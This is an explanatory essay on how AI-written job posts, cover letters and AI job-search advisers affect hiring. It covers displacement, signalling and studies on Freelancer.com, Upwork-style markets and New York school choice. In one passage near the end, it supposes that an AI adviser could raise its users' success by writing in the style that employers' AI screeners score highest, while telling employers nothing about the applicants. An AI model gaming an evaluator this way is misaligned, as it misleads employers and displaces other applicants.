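The AI drafts were also more generic. In the researchers' model, employers can hire only if at least one applicant has skills close enough to what the job needs, and a vague post attracts people with a wider range of skills. Suppose each applicant to a carefully written post has a 10 per cent chance of being suitable. With ten applicants, the employer has a 65 per cent chance of finding someone (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If a vague post lowers each applicant's chance to 5 per cent, the employer's chance falls to 40 per cent. An AI draft might fall in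 between, giving each applicant a 7 per cent chance of being suitable and the employer a 52 per cent chance of finding someone. The draft would help employers who would otherwise have written a vague post, but make hiring less likely for those who would have written a careful one and now accept the draft to save effort.

The result looks much worse once we count job seekers' time. Dividing the figures in the table gives 85 applications per hire without the offer and 110 with it. Employers spent about 42 minutes writing posts for each hire without the offer and 29 with it. The AI therefore saved employers about 13 minutes per hire, while job seekers sent 25 more applications. If each application took more than about half a minute, job seekers lost more time than employers saved.

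The figures differ slightly in the 2025 version, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, where the offer made employers 19 per cent more likely to post a job and cut writing time by 44 per cent, again without increasing matches. Wiles and Horton estimate that, per post, the welfare loss from wasting job seekers' time was six times the value of the time employers saved.

That estimate depends on how many of the applications were extra. Employers with and without the offer were advertising to the same freelancers, who might have applied to other jobs on the site if the AI-written posts hadn't been there. If so, the posts added less application time than the comparison suggests, though freelancers would still have wasted effort on posts less likely to lead to work. The experiment also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. A newer model might write more specific posts, but this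 would not stop employers from advertising jobs they don't much want to fill.

### Time that was worth spending

Some search effort is useful because it gives the other side information. Before AI, a long and detailed job post usually meant that an employer had spent time on it, which job seekers could take as a sign that the employer was serious. According to MIT Sloan, the AI-written posts were all about the same length, so job seekers could no longer tell which employers were serious.

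Applicants can also save time by being careless. Fortune (2025) reports a complaint about people who used AI to send thousands of applications a day and came to interviews unsure what the company did. Someone who spends two hours reading about a company may decide not to apply, which saves the employer an interview and may save the applicant from an unsuitable job.

Hours per hire can reward this carelessness. Suppose someone searching carefully would spend 40 hours finding a job and stay in it. With an AI adviser, they instead spend 30 hours, take a job that doesn't suit them, leave after a month and spend another 30 hours finding one that does. Hours per hire fall from 40 to 30, but total search time rises from 40 to 60 hours. Dividing the hours by the number of jobs that last at least six months would show this increase, though retention has the weaknesses described earlier.

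## Whether better applicants bring more places or only compete for fixed ones

When hiring gets easier, an employer who had put off filling a post may decide to go ahead. An advised person could then get a job without taking it from someone else, and a score based only on the adviser's own clients would be about right. But if the number of jobs stays the same whatever applicants do, clients get jobs that other job seekers would have got, and only counting results across the whole market will show this.

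Economists analyse this with a ratio called labour market tightness:

tightness = vacancies ÷ total search effort

Total search effort depends on how many people are looking for work, how many hours they spend and how well they use them, so advice that makes someone's search more effective raises it. A market is tighter when it has more vacancies relative to total search effort. In a tighter market, each hour of searching is more likely to lead to a job, and each vacancy takes longer to fill. Camille Landais, Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez use this ratio to study the reverse case in unemployment insurance, asking whether other people find jobs more easily if benefits lead some to search less.

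### How employers respond to easier hiring

Many models of the labour market assume free entry, meaning that firms keep opening vacancies as long as doing so is profitable. Suppose a vacancy costs £500 a week to advertise and manage, and filling it is worth £5,000 to the firm. Firms will open vacancies until the average one takes ten weeks to fill. If better advice makes job seekers more effective and vacancies start to fill in eight weeks, a new vacancy costs £4,000 and is still worth £5,000, so firms open more until the wait is back to ten weeks. Tightness then returns to its original level, and an unadvised job seeker has the same chance of finding a job as before.

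This works only if the next worker is worth as much to the firm as the last. A café with two cooks may gain a lot from a third and very little from a seventh. If cooks' pay doesn't fall to match, the café will stop hiring at some point, even if good cooks apply every day and advertising is free. In *Do Matching Frictions Explain Unemployment?*, Michaillat (2012) builds a model in which jobs are scarce because extra workers add less and less and pay doesn't fully adjust. He points out that in earlier models, firms would hire everybody if recruiting cost nothing, so nobody who searched hard enough would stay unemployed. In his model, people can search hard and still be unemployed because there are too few jobs.

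The queue for jobs is longest in a recession. Recruiting is already easy and cheap then, so making it easier still gives firms little reason to hire more people. This fits the French experiment, where other job seekers lost more in weak labour markets.

The two cases imply different displacement rates. Suppose 100 job seekers each supply one unit of search effort and firms have 100 vacancies, so tightness is 1. Each unit of effort leads to a job with probability 0.4 times the square root of tightness, so 40 people find work. Advice then makes half the job seekers 50 per cent more effective, which raises total search effort to 125.

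| | Firms open vacancies until tightness recovers | Firms keep 100 vacancies open | The number of jobs stays at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | 125 | 100 | 80 |
| Tightness | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Advised people who find work | 30 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| Unadvised people who find work | 20 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Total who find work | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Direct effect | 20 points | 18 points | 16 points |
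| Displacement rate | 0 | about 0.3 | 1 |

An ordinary trial would find a similar gap in all three markets, although one gains ten jobs and another gains none. In the middle column, the extra jobs come from filling vacancies that would otherwise have stayed open. In the last column, vacancies fall to 80 because firms with a fixed number of posts need to advertise less when applicants are easier to find.

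Advice that teaches people to do the job better could create more jobs than advice on searching. If it raises the value of a typical hire from £5,000 to £6,000, firms can afford to advertise for 12 weeks instead of 10, so they open still more vacancies. Unadvised people then find work more easily too. But coaching that leads firms to hire weaker workers would lower the value of a typical hire, so firms would open fewer vacancies.

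### Newcomers whom no employer has tried

Employers may also leave work undone because they can't tell which beginners are good. Pallais (2014) argues in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* that firms hire too few inexperienced workers because each firm pays to find out how good a beginner is, but the beginner gets the benefit once the result is public.

Suppose half of all beginners are capable. An employer makes £40 by hiring a capable beginner for a small task and loses £60 by hiring one who isn't. Hiring one at random loses £10 on average, so no employer does it. If somebody paid for each beginner's first task and published a rating, employers could hire the capable half and make £40 on each. A first employer can't recover the £10 by keeping a capable worker on at low pay, because other employers can see the rating and will bid for the same person.

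Pallais tested this on an online marketplace by hiring 952 randomly selected workers and giving them either detailed or coarse public evaluations. The workers she hired did substantially better at finding later work than those she didn't, and those who got detailed evaluations did better still.

This supports one way the number of jobs could grow, but the workers' later success doesn't show that it did. An employer who hired a newly rated beginner might otherwise have hired an established freelancer for the same task. We would need to know whether employers bought more work in total. An AI adviser would also need some equivalent of the rating, such as a work sample completed under supervision. Telling a capable beginner to sound more confident gives the employer no new information if every other beginner gets the same advice.

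### Business training in Kenyan markets

Small businesses provide better evidence that some people can gain without taking from their competitors. *Growing Markets through Business Training for Female Entrepreneurs* (McKenzie and Puerto, 2021) tested whether trained shopkeepers in Kenya took customers from untrained ones. They might have, because the markets were small and remote, and many women in them sold the same fruit, vegetables, grain and dried fish.

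According to the pre-publication version, McKenzie and Puerto studied 3,537 businesses run by women in 157 rural markets. They randomly chose 93 markets for the training, then randomly invited about half of the women in those markets. The free five-day course covered bookkeeping, pricing, marketing and new business ideas. About 78 per cent of the women invited attended at least one day. Some later also got a mentor, which made no clear difference to their sales or profits.

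Three years after the course, the invited women's weekly sales were 18 per cent higher than those of women in markets without training, and their profits were 15 per cent higher. The uninvited women in the same markets had no detectable loss. Total sales by the women in the study were 13.7 per cent higher in markets with training. Total profits were 9.2 per cent higher, but that difference was not statistically significant.

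If 54 per cent of the women sell 18 per cent more and the rest sell the same amount, total sales should rise by about 10 per cent. The estimated rise is 13.7 per cent, and the difference could be chance or a small benefit to the uninvited women. If the trained women had only taken customers from the others, total sales would not have risen.

The trained women were about 10 percentage points more likely to have introduced a new product, such as avocados, fertiliser or hair oil. They were also more likely to open at a set time each day, and they didn't charge less. Some of the extra income seems to have stayed in the market, since the typical owner estimated that a quarter to a half of customers also ran businesses there.

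McKenzie and Puerto also looked for losses outside the study group and found no significant ones, four years after the course, among men who ran businesses in the same markets. The main results also held when they left out markets within five kilometres of another market, where customers could most easily have switched. But the trained women worked about four hours more each week for additional profits of about $2.60.

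The results after one year were less encouraging, because the uninvited women's weekly sales appeared to have fallen. That fall was significant only at the 10 per cent level, however, and several other measures suggested the opposite. Researchers who stopped then might have concluded that the training had partly moved customers from one business to another. The owners seem to have built up their stock gradually by reinvesting profits, so a market may need years to grow.

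It's hard to say how far this applies to advice for job seekers. A customer can buy tomatoes from one stall and hair oil from another, but an employer with one vacancy usually hires one person. The closest parallel is probably a freelancer who learns to offer a service that clients couldn't find before. McKenzie and Puerto limit their conclusion to underdeveloped markets, where many sellers offer the same few things.

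### Recommending high schools in New York

The number of places in a school is much closer to fixed, at least within a single year. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Cornell University and New York City Public Schools, reports what happened when they recommended good high schools to students who rarely apply to them.

New York students rank the programmes they want from more than 900, and an algorithm gives each student at most one place. The city's website shows a student's chance of getting into a programme as high, medium or low, where "high" means at least 99 per cent. The researchers wanted to recommend programmes that a student had a high chance of getting into, at high-performing schools within 45 minutes of the student's home. They chose students from middle schools that had sent fewer than 15 per cent of their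 pupils to such schools.

But the city had estimated these chances before anyone followed the recommendations. If hundreds of students with a 99 per cent chance apply to a programme with 50 places left, it will reject most of them.

#### Unrestricted and balanced recommendations

The researchers simulated this with the lists students had submitted for 2024–25. They assumed that a certain share of the students who received recommendations would put one at the top of their list, then reran the admissions algorithm. They compared recommending every suitable programme to every eligible student with a balanced method that limited how many students heard about each programme. They set the limits so that programmes would still accept at least 80 per cent of applicants with a high chance of admission. The balanced method also gave as many students as possible one recommendation before giving anyone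 a second.

| | Unrestricted, 20% follow | Balanced, 20% follow | Unrestricted, 50% follow | Balanced, 50% follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 26,325 | 16,175 | 26,325 | 7,021 |
| Students who got any | 11,417 | 9,804 | 11,417 | 6,227 |
| Applicants accepted | 70% | 89% | 45% | 80% |
| Matches to a recommended programme | 1,597 | 1,744 | 2,589 | 2,515 |

When 20 per cent of students followed a recommendation, the balanced method produced 147 more matches from about 10,000 fewer recommendations. The limits alone did not achieve this. When the researchers used the same limits without spreading recommendations across students, 16,175 recommendations reached only 7,838 people and produced 1,520 matches.

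At 50 per cent, the unrestricted method produced slightly more matches but many more rejections. Judging by the acceptance rates, programmes turned away about 3,200 students who had followed a recommendation, compared with about 600 under the balanced method. At 20 per cent, the figures were about 700 and 200.

Students with few options were rejected most often. With unrestricted recommendations and 20 per cent following them, only 51.6 per cent of applicants with one suitable programme got in, compared with 91.3 per cent of those with five or more. The balanced method raised these figures to 76.2 and 95.8 per cent. In the Bronx, many students had just one suitable programme nearby, so they all got the same recommendation.

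Real recommendations have also caused crowding, as in Chile's school choice system. The study cites Christopher Neilson's *A Decade of Centralized School Choice Admission in Chile* (2026) for this example.

#### The trial

For admissions in 2025–26, the researchers emailed recommendations to the parents of 444 students and compared these students with 822 who got only the city's usual messages. The recommendations covered 15 programmes. The researchers set stricter limits than in the simulations, aiming to keep acceptance at 95 per cent or more even if 40 per cent of students followed the advice. They also worked out which programmes they would have recommended to each student in the comparison group.

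Of the students whose parents got the emails, 16.4 per cent listed a recommended programme, compared with 10.5 per cent of the comparison group (p = 0.011, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the emails had no effect). The share who got a place in one was 5.6 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent (p = 0.071). Without an adjustment for borough and school size, that p-value rises to 0.104. This is fairly strong evidence that the emails changed applications, but only suggestive evidence that they changed admissions.

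The difference in admissions is about ten students. It also shrinks if we count places in any of the 15 programmes, including ones the researchers hadn't recommended to that student. On that measure, 8.3 per cent of the emailed group and 6.3 per cent of the comparison group got in, and the difference could easily be chance.

No student in the emailed group was rejected from a recommended programme, but only 25 students' applications were considered for one, so this doesn't show that the limits would work on a large scale. The comparison group, which received no emails, had one rejection among 28. The trial was also far too small to measure who lost a place.

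#### Students who lost places

The simulations suggest that students with a medium or low chance of acceptance would lose out. With the balanced method and 20 per cent following a recommendation, the average acceptance rate fell from 63.8 to 49.0 per cent for students with a medium chance and from 8.4 to 5.6 per cent for those with a low chance.

The researchers set out to protect students whom the city had told to expect a place, and knowingly accepted that others would be displaced. Of the displaced students, 13 per cent came from the middle schools that the project was meant to help, and about 76 per cent were eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, compared with 86 per cent of the students who gained places. The recommendations therefore moved places towards poorer students on average, but most of the displaced students were also from poorer families.

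The researchers also caution that getting a place in a recommended programme "does not necessarily imply an individual welfare gain." They didn't know what each student wanted, and they judged schools partly by graduation rates, which depend on who attends as well as how much the school helps. In a survey, the most common reason families gave for ignoring a recommendation was that the programme's subject didn't interest the student. Some students may have followed a recommendation without fully understanding what they were giving up.

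Finally, the researchers estimated how many matches recommendations could produce without more school places. If every student followed the advice, the 15 programmes could take 873 of 4,982 eligible students while still accepting 95 per cent of applicants with a high chance of admission. Only 42 students had made such a match that year. Exceeding 873 would require adding places or turning away more applicants with a high chance.

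### What can improve when places are fixed

Even when the number of seats is fixed, some may be empty. In the New York simulations, 28 of the 56 programmes had spare capacity before any recommendations were made. Suppose a girl learns about an empty seat at a school she prefers to her current one. When she moves, her old seat can go to a boy who would otherwise have gone somewhere he liked less. Both are better off and nobody has lost a place, although the number of children in school hasn't changed.

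Advice can also help students find places that suit them better. If a keen biologist would end up in a dance programme and a keen dancer in a biology programme because neither knew about the other option, advising both can lead to a swap that benefits both. More often one student gains and another loses, as with Ana and Ben, and the New York match counts don't show whether the gain or the loss is larger. Before sending the recommendations, researchers could ask students what they want, then compare how well the winners' and losers' eventual places match those answers.

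Fewer rejections are also a gain, but how much of one depends on the rules. A New York student who is rejected by one programme is considered for the next on their list, so the main harms may be disappointment and less trust in the city's advice. Rejection does more harm when it leaves someone without any place. The New York researchers cite simulations by Kenny Peng and colleagues in which each student made the changes to their list that would have been best if nobody else had changed theirs. When many students did this at once, many ended up without a match. In a job market, steering people away from hopeless applications also saves time for applicants and employers.

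### How to tell whether places will expand

If a law fixes the number of training posts for surgeons, better applicants can't increase it until the law changes. But a hospital that has advertised for nurses for a year without success will probably hire the next good one who applies. An adviser that helps applicants for both jobs will therefore have a different displacement rate for each.

In less obvious cases, it helps to look at what employers do when they have more good applicants than vacancies. An employer's records may show whether it sometimes hires the runner-up too, or creates a post for a strong candidate. They may also show how many vacancies closed without a hire, and whether this was due to a lack of suitable applicants or a budget cut. If almost every vacancy attracts several people who could do the job, and employers never hire more than one of them, most of what an advised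 person gains is probably lost by another applicant.

Researchers can't tell from these records whether employers would open more vacancies if applicants in the whole area improved. They would need a two-stage experiment that counts vacancies as well as hires. In the earlier example, the gap between advised and unadvised people was 20 points when jobs expanded and 16 when they didn't, a difference that a trial could easily miss. But open vacancies rose from 100 to 125 in the first case and fell from 100 to 80 in the second.

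Researchers should check vacancy counts against hires, because Wiles and Horton found that AI-written job posts can increase vacancies without increasing hires. Researchers should also keep counting long enough to include firms that expand slowly, and repeat the count when the economy changes.

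## Whether AI-written applications help or hinder employers in choosing

Even when the number of jobs is fixed, advice may produce a sorting gain by helping employers find the people who suit them best. Employers judge this partly from applications, so an AI adviser can help by making clear why someone fits the job. But if it makes everyone sound equally suitable, employers may choose worse than before.

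### Letters as costly signals

The view that education can signal ability without adding to it goes back to the economist Michael Spence's work in 1973. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies the same reasoning to cover letters. More able workers put more effort into a letter because the effort is less of a burden to them, so a carefully tailored letter is a sign of ability, even if the job involves no writing.

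Suppose five strong and five weak freelancers apply for a job. The work is worth £500 to the employer if a strong freelancer does it and £300 if a weak one does, and the job is worth £200 to whoever gets it. Tailoring a letter takes £10 worth of a strong applicant's time and £40 worth of a weak one's. The employer picks one of the tailored letters at random.

If only the strong applicants tailor their letters, each has a one in five chance of the job. That chance is worth £40, and tailoring costs them £10 each. A weak applicant who also tailored a letter would have a one in six chance, worth about £33, but would spend £40 to get it. Weak applicants therefore don't tailor theirs, and the employer always hires someone strong.

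Now suppose all ten applicants use a free AI tool to tailor their letters. The employer can no longer tell the applicants apart.

| | Costly letters | Free letters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the employer hires a strong applicant | 100% | 50% |
| Average value of the work | £500 | £400 |
| Total cost of writing letters | £50 | £0 |
| Average gain for each strong applicant | £30 | £20 |
| Average gain for each weak applicant | £0 | £20 |

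The employer loses £100 and the applicants save writing time worth £50, so together they are £50 worse off. Weak applicants have a reason to tailor their letters once doing so costs less than about £33, so letters begin to be less useful for identifying strong applicants even before they are free to write.

The total falls only because the example assumes that strong applicants are worth an extra £200 in this job alone. If they were worth an extra £200 in any job, as in the earlier model of clearer résumés, free letters would simply save £50 of effort.

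The tool would get an excellent outcome score based on its first user's results. If one weak applicant has the tool and nobody else does, his chance of getting the job rises from zero to one in six. Each strong applicant's chance falls from one in five to one in six, so he gains only what they lose. The employer also loses, because the average value of the work falls to about £467.

### An AI letter writer on Freelancer.com

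On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com gave many of its users an AI tool that wrote a letter tailored to the job post with one click. Freelancers could edit the letter or send it as it was, and employers couldn't see who had used the tool. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Cui and colleagues study 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023.

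The tool came with membership plans costing $8.95 a month or more. Almost two thirds of people with access tried it, and they used it for 16.8 per cent of all letters in the market after its launch. Most hardly edited the results, and users sent over three quarters of the AI letters within a minute of clicking the button.

The researchers measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Before the tool arrived, employers seemed to value tailoring. They were about 17 per cent more likely to choose an applicant whose letter was one standard deviation more tailored than another's.

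#### The effect on people with access

Cui and colleagues compared the change in callback rate among workers who had access to the tool with the change among those who didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. A callback meant that an employer started a private chat with an applicant. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the callback rate rises from 7.4 to 7.5 per cent among workers with access and falls from 7.2 to 6.9 per cent among the others. The estimated effect is 0.1 minus −0.3, or 0.4 percentage points.

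This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool arrived, so Cui and colleagues also had to assume that GPT-4's effect on each group had settled by then.

Access to the tool made letters more tailored by 0.16 standard deviations. It also appeared to raise callbacks by 0.38 percentage points, a relative increase of 5.2 per cent, but Cui and colleagues say this result is not robust. It no longer holds if the callback trends of the two groups would have differed by plausible amounts without the tool. They might well have, since before the launch workers with access sent about 19 applications per active week, and the others sent about two.

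Even if the 5.2 per cent is right, much of it may be positional, as in the made-up Town A, where three quarters of the estimated gain comes from the decline among workers without the tool. Cui and colleagues recognise that the two groups compete for the same jobs, but they think this competition probably affected both about equally, in which case the estimate is a direct effect.

#### The effect on everyone else

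After the tool's launch, the same increase in a letter's tailoring raised the chance of a callback only about half as much as before, a fall of 52 per cent. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

People who didn't use the tool also got less from tailoring their letters. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70 per cent for letters that freelancers wrote with the tool and by 36 per cent for the rest. Freelancers may have written some of the rest with ChatGPT, which the researchers couldn't observe. But those who still wrote every letter themselves probably got less from tailoring because other people had stopped writing their own. We would miss this spillover if we counted only the jobs that users of the tool took from these freelancers.

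The link fell by 51 per cent among employers who had hired on the site before the launch and by 28.5 per cent among those who hadn't. The experienced employers may have noticed that the letters had changed.

Employers turned instead to work histories. The site gives each worker a reputation score based on past work and reviews. The link between this score and callbacks grew by 22 per cent, although the link between the score and final offers didn't detectably change. Cui and colleagues point out that this may favour established workers over newcomers. A beginner with no reviews, who could once stand out by writing an unusually thoughtful letter, now has fewer ways to do so.

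Besides the stable completion rate, they found no discernible change in the share of jobs for which employers interviewed or hired someone. Bids and winning bids were stable too. So if the tool helped its users win more jobs, those jobs would probably have gone to other freelancers otherwise. But the study had no part of the site without the tool to compare against, so a small change in the totals could be hard to tell from ordinary variation.

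### A simulated market without letters

Galdin and Silbert also used data from Freelancer.com, but over a longer period. They collected about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, including nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They had a language model score each letter from 0 to 18, giving most weight to evidence that the applicant had read and understood the job post.

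Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Workers who spent longer on a letter usually got a higher score and were also more likely to do the job well. Among hired workers, those whose letters scored three points higher were 5 percentage points more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating.

In the data from after March 2024, the same improvement in a letter was worth only about $15, and a higher score no longer predicted a five-star job. Among letters from the site's AI tool, those that people spent longer on scored lower. Scores were more spread out than before, so employers could still see differences between letters, but they could no longer use those differences to tell who would do good work.

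Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT can't isolate the effect of weaker signals, because other things also changed, such as the average number of applications per job, which rose from 29 to 63. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market and estimated it on data from before ChatGPT.

In the model, workers differ in ability and in the cost to them of doing the job, which is higher, for instance, if they could be doing other work. Each worker chooses how much to bid and how much effort to put into the letter. The researchers used the data to calculate how the chance of getting a job depended on both choices, then worked out what ability and cost would make each worker's actual choices worthwhile. If someone puts a lot of effort into a letter when others with the same chances wouldn't, the effort must be easier for them, and the model treats this as ability.

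They then simulated the same market with no informative letters at all. Employers still see each worker's bid, reputation and country.

| | Change when letters carry no information |
|---|---|
| How often employers hire workers in the top fifth by ability | −19% |
| How often employers hire workers in the bottom fifth | +14% |
| Average winning bid | −5% |
| Share of jobs for which employers hire someone | −1.5% |
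| Workers' surplus | −4% |
| Employers' surplus | up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

A worker's surplus is what they earn minus the cost of doing the job and writing applications. An employer's surplus is the value of the work minus what they pay for it. Employers get weaker workers but pay less, so their surplus stays about the same. Workers as a group lose surplus because they earn less and get slightly fewer jobs, even though they no longer spend time on letters.

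Who gets the jobs changes much more than the total does. An AI adviser would therefore look good if scored on outcomes for workers in the bottom fifth, and very harmful if scored on outcomes for those in the top fifth.

The loss depends on how workers' ability relates to their costs. Galdin and Silbert estimate that more able workers tend to have somewhat higher costs, so they can't easily make up for the loss of letters by bidding lower. If the most able workers were also the cheapest, employers could find them by choosing the lowest bid. The loss also depends on how much employers can learn from other sources. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics account for only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability, so reputation is a poor substitute for letters, even if employers now rely on it more.

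The figures for ability warrant caution because they are inferred largely from the effort people put into letters, and may underrate a good programmer who dislikes writing. If so, losing informative letters would do less harm than the simulation suggests, because some of the workers who lose jobs would be better at applying than at programming.

### Why the two studies differ on the total

Cui and colleagues found little change in the real market as a whole in about the first five months after the tool's launch. During that time, people used the tool for about one letter in six, and tailoring was still linked to callbacks, about half as strongly as before. Galdin and Silbert found a loss, but in a simulated market where employers learn nothing from letters.

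The two studies also start at different points. ChatGPT was already available throughout the period Cui and colleagues studied, and Galdin and Silbert found that letters had begun to matter less soon after its release. Some of the damage may have happened before Cui and colleagues' data begin.

Even a complete loss of information would be hard to spot in the totals. In the simulation, it lowers the share of jobs that employers fill from 40.9 to 40.2 per cent. If losing half the information did half the damage, the share would fall by about 0.3 points and total surplus by half a per cent. The ability of the hired workers changes more noticeably, but completion rates are a crude measure of it, since a client might accept both an excellent website and a mediocre one. The two sets of results are therefore compatible.

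### Dutch students and recruiters

Employers hiring freelancers can check past reviews, but people applying for their first full-time job have few signals to offer besides their application. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, in *Labor Market Signals*, tested ChatGPT in that setting in spring 2024. They had 137 students at two Dutch universities write a letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. They let a random half use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and blocked it for the rest. Two recruiters from the relevant company then graded each application without knowing about the experiment.

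The letters of students with ChatGPT were 0.22 standard deviations better on average, although the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The clearest improvements were in the introductions and closings. ChatGPT did not detectably improve students' explanations of why they wanted the job, even though they repeatedly asked it for help with them. Recruiters cared most about these explanations, which may be why they were not detectably more willing to interview the students who had used ChatGPT.

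The study was too small to establish that ChatGPT makes no difference to interviews. Its margin of error runs from a drop of about a quarter in the odds of a better interview rating to more than a doubling. The recruiters were also rating how likely they would be to invite someone, not sending real invitations.

Weaker applicants improved more than stronger ones, so the letters became less useful for telling them apart. Cui and colleagues found the same on Freelancer.com, where people who had written less tailored letters before gained the most from the tool.

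In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues showed some of the letters to 401 other recruiters. When recruiters knew which letters had involved ChatGPT, they gave higher ratings to the best letters written without it and were more willing to interview their writers. But the researchers also report that recruiters were no better than chance at recognising AI help on their own. Disclosure could restore some of the reward for writing a good letter, but applicants who use AI have little reason to disclose it.

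The researchers also used a model of the job market to estimate how much efficiency the market loses when firms trust letters less. One version of the paper puts the loss at up to 6 per cent, and what appears to be a later version at no more than 0.8 per cent. Because the same experiments led to such different estimates, neither figure is a good guide to the size of the loss.

### When AI help makes applicants easier to tell apart

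*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that AI help can make applicants' ability harder or easier to see, depending on who benefits most. Suppose an expert's letter would score 7 without AI and a novice's would score 4. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's letter and 3 to the novice's, the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1. If it adds 3 to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, the gap grows to 5, and the employer can pick out the expert more easily.

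In their model, the quality of a letter is the sum of the writer's expertise, their effort, luck, and the boost they get from AI. Employers see only the total. We can measure how informative letters are by the share of the variation in expertise that employers can infer from them. Let V be the variance of expertise, N the variance of luck and B the variance of the AI boost. C is the covariance between expertise and the boost, which is positive if experts gain more and negative if novices do. The share is then:

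- without AI: V ÷ (V + N)
- with AI: (V + C)² ÷ [V × (V + N + B + 2C)]

Cowgill and colleagues illustrate the model with V and N equal to 1 and B equal to 2. Without AI, employers can infer 50 per cent of the variation in expertise. If experts and novices gain equally on average, so that C is zero, the share falls to 25 per cent, because some people are better at using AI than others and employers can't tell who they are. If C is 1, the share rises to 67 per cent. With these numbers, AI makes choosing easier only if C exceeds about 0.62, which means experts have to gain a good deal more than novices.

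To see which case is more realistic, Cowgill and colleagues ran experiments in 2023. They asked 343 people to write pitches for a job or a business idea, both in a field where they had experience and in one where they didn't. Each person first wrote without ChatGPT and could then use it to revise. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing estimated how likely each writer was to have worked in the field.

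These estimates were 4 to 9 per cent less accurate when writers could use ChatGPT. Evaluators were also more interested in paying for other evidence, such as a background check. However, accuracy improved for writers from non-English-speaking countries, among whom experts gained more from ChatGPT than novices. Even with limited English, an expert may know enough of the field's vocabulary to get a good pitch out of ChatGPT, while a novice may not.

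The pitches written with ChatGPT were also second drafts, so some of the difference may come from revising. The evaluators knew which pitches involved ChatGPT. Employers usually have to guess, so their mistakes could be larger.

#### Removing noise

The result for non-English-speaking countries gives some support to the more optimistic view that writing help removes differences unrelated to ability. Suppose a programmer with an ability of 8 writes poor English, so her letter reads like a 5. A fluent rival with an ability of 6 writes a letter that reads like a 6. The employer chooses the rival, but would choose the better programmer if software corrected her English. In the formula, such help reduces N. If it halved N and did nothing else, the share that employers could infer would rise from 50 to 67 per cent.

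Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton's trial of a grammar checker fits this view, because the tool helped new freelancers get hired without making employers detectably less satisfied. But a grammar checker only corrects what the applicant has written, so a vague letter from someone who hasn't read the job post stays vague. An AI letter writer also supplies content based on the job post, so the letter sounds attentive even if the applicant hasn't read the post.

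Galdin and Silbert's data suggest that it matters whether a tool corrects a letter or writes it. Before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com would pay more for an applicant whose letter responded to the details of the job. They did not detectably pay more for good grammar, a professional tone or a list of relevant skills. A tool that corrected only grammar would have left the part employers valued unchanged, but the AI letter-writing tool imitated it.

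Whether AI helps employers choose also depends on the applicant's aim. Galdin and Silbert distinguish between using AI to persuade and using it to inform, and expect more informing where jobs are easier to get. A nurse with several offers might use an adviser to explain that she prefers night shifts and wants to work with children. She has no reason to exaggerate, because that would only get her a job she doesn't want. A hospital that reads her letter can place her better, which is a sorting gain. But when 60 people compete for one job, each has a reason to claim whatever the employer wants to hear.

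### How employers may respond

These experiments used old tools. Newer models may write more convincingly about why someone wants a job, which was the part that GPT-3.5 did not detectably improve for the Dutch students. But AI tools didn't need to write especially well for letters on Freelancer.com to stop showing who had made an effort. Before ChatGPT, freelancers there spent an average of about a minute and a half reading a job post and writing a letter, so a tool only had to match what they wrote in that time.

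Better AI could weaken other signals too, including take-home assignments. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) models an employer who hires a fixed share of applicants and can't observe their real quality or their skill at improving their materials with AI. Both strengthen an application, which limits how well the employer can choose under any screening rule, including one that hires partly at random. Asking for longer or harder written work may simply favour people who are good with AI.

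Employers can also use AI to read applications. According to *Resume-ing Control* (2026), hiring software now has AI features for every stage before the final offer, though the people interviewed for the study did not mention using AI-led screening or interview scoring. AI screening could create a new kind of positional gain. Abbas Nejad and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored letters it had helped write higher than the human recruiters did, even though it wasn't told which ones they were. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that AI evaluators score some models' letters higher regardless of the candidate's quality. An AI adviser could raise its users' success rate by writing in the style that the employer's software scores highest, without telling the employer anything about those users.

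Another response is to watch people work. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial contracts, which let employers learn about ability on the job. In the example with ten freelancers, suppose a paid trial task costs £30 and reliably identifies a strong applicant, and the employer tests people one at a time until someone passes. This would take about 1.8 trials on average and cost £55. The employer would get £500 worth of work, or £445 after paying for the trials, which is £45 more than from choosing at random. Since the applicants no longer spend £50 on writing letters, the total would be only £5 lower than when letters were costly.

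## How to correct one adviser's score for the people it displaces

Measuring results for everyone in a market takes dozens of separate towns and some control over who gets the advice, which the developer of an AI adviser may not have. An easier approach is to keep the adviser's own score and subtract an estimate of what other people lost.

The simplest correction uses the displacement rate, which is the number of places other people lose for each extra place that advised people win:

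net gain = advised group's gain over an unadvised market × (1 − displacement rate)

In Town B, advised people gained seven jobs and unadvised people lost three. The displacement rate is 3/7, so the net gain is 7 × (1 − 3/7), or four jobs.

The correction overstates the gain if we apply it to the result of a trial inside the town. Such a trial shows a gain of ten jobs, which includes the three jobs the other group lost, and multiplying ten by 4/7 gives 5.7 jobs. A new adviser with few users largely avoids this error because it hardly affects the comparison group. Its developer can measure the users' gain with an ordinary trial, but has to get the displacement rate from somewhere else.

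### Borrowing a rate from another experiment

The obvious source for the displacement rate is an existing two-stage experiment, but a rate from one market can be badly wrong in another. In Town A, for example, the rate is one. Town B's agency would report a net gain of zero instead of four if it used that rate, while Town A's agency would claim nearly three jobs that don't exist if it used Town B's.

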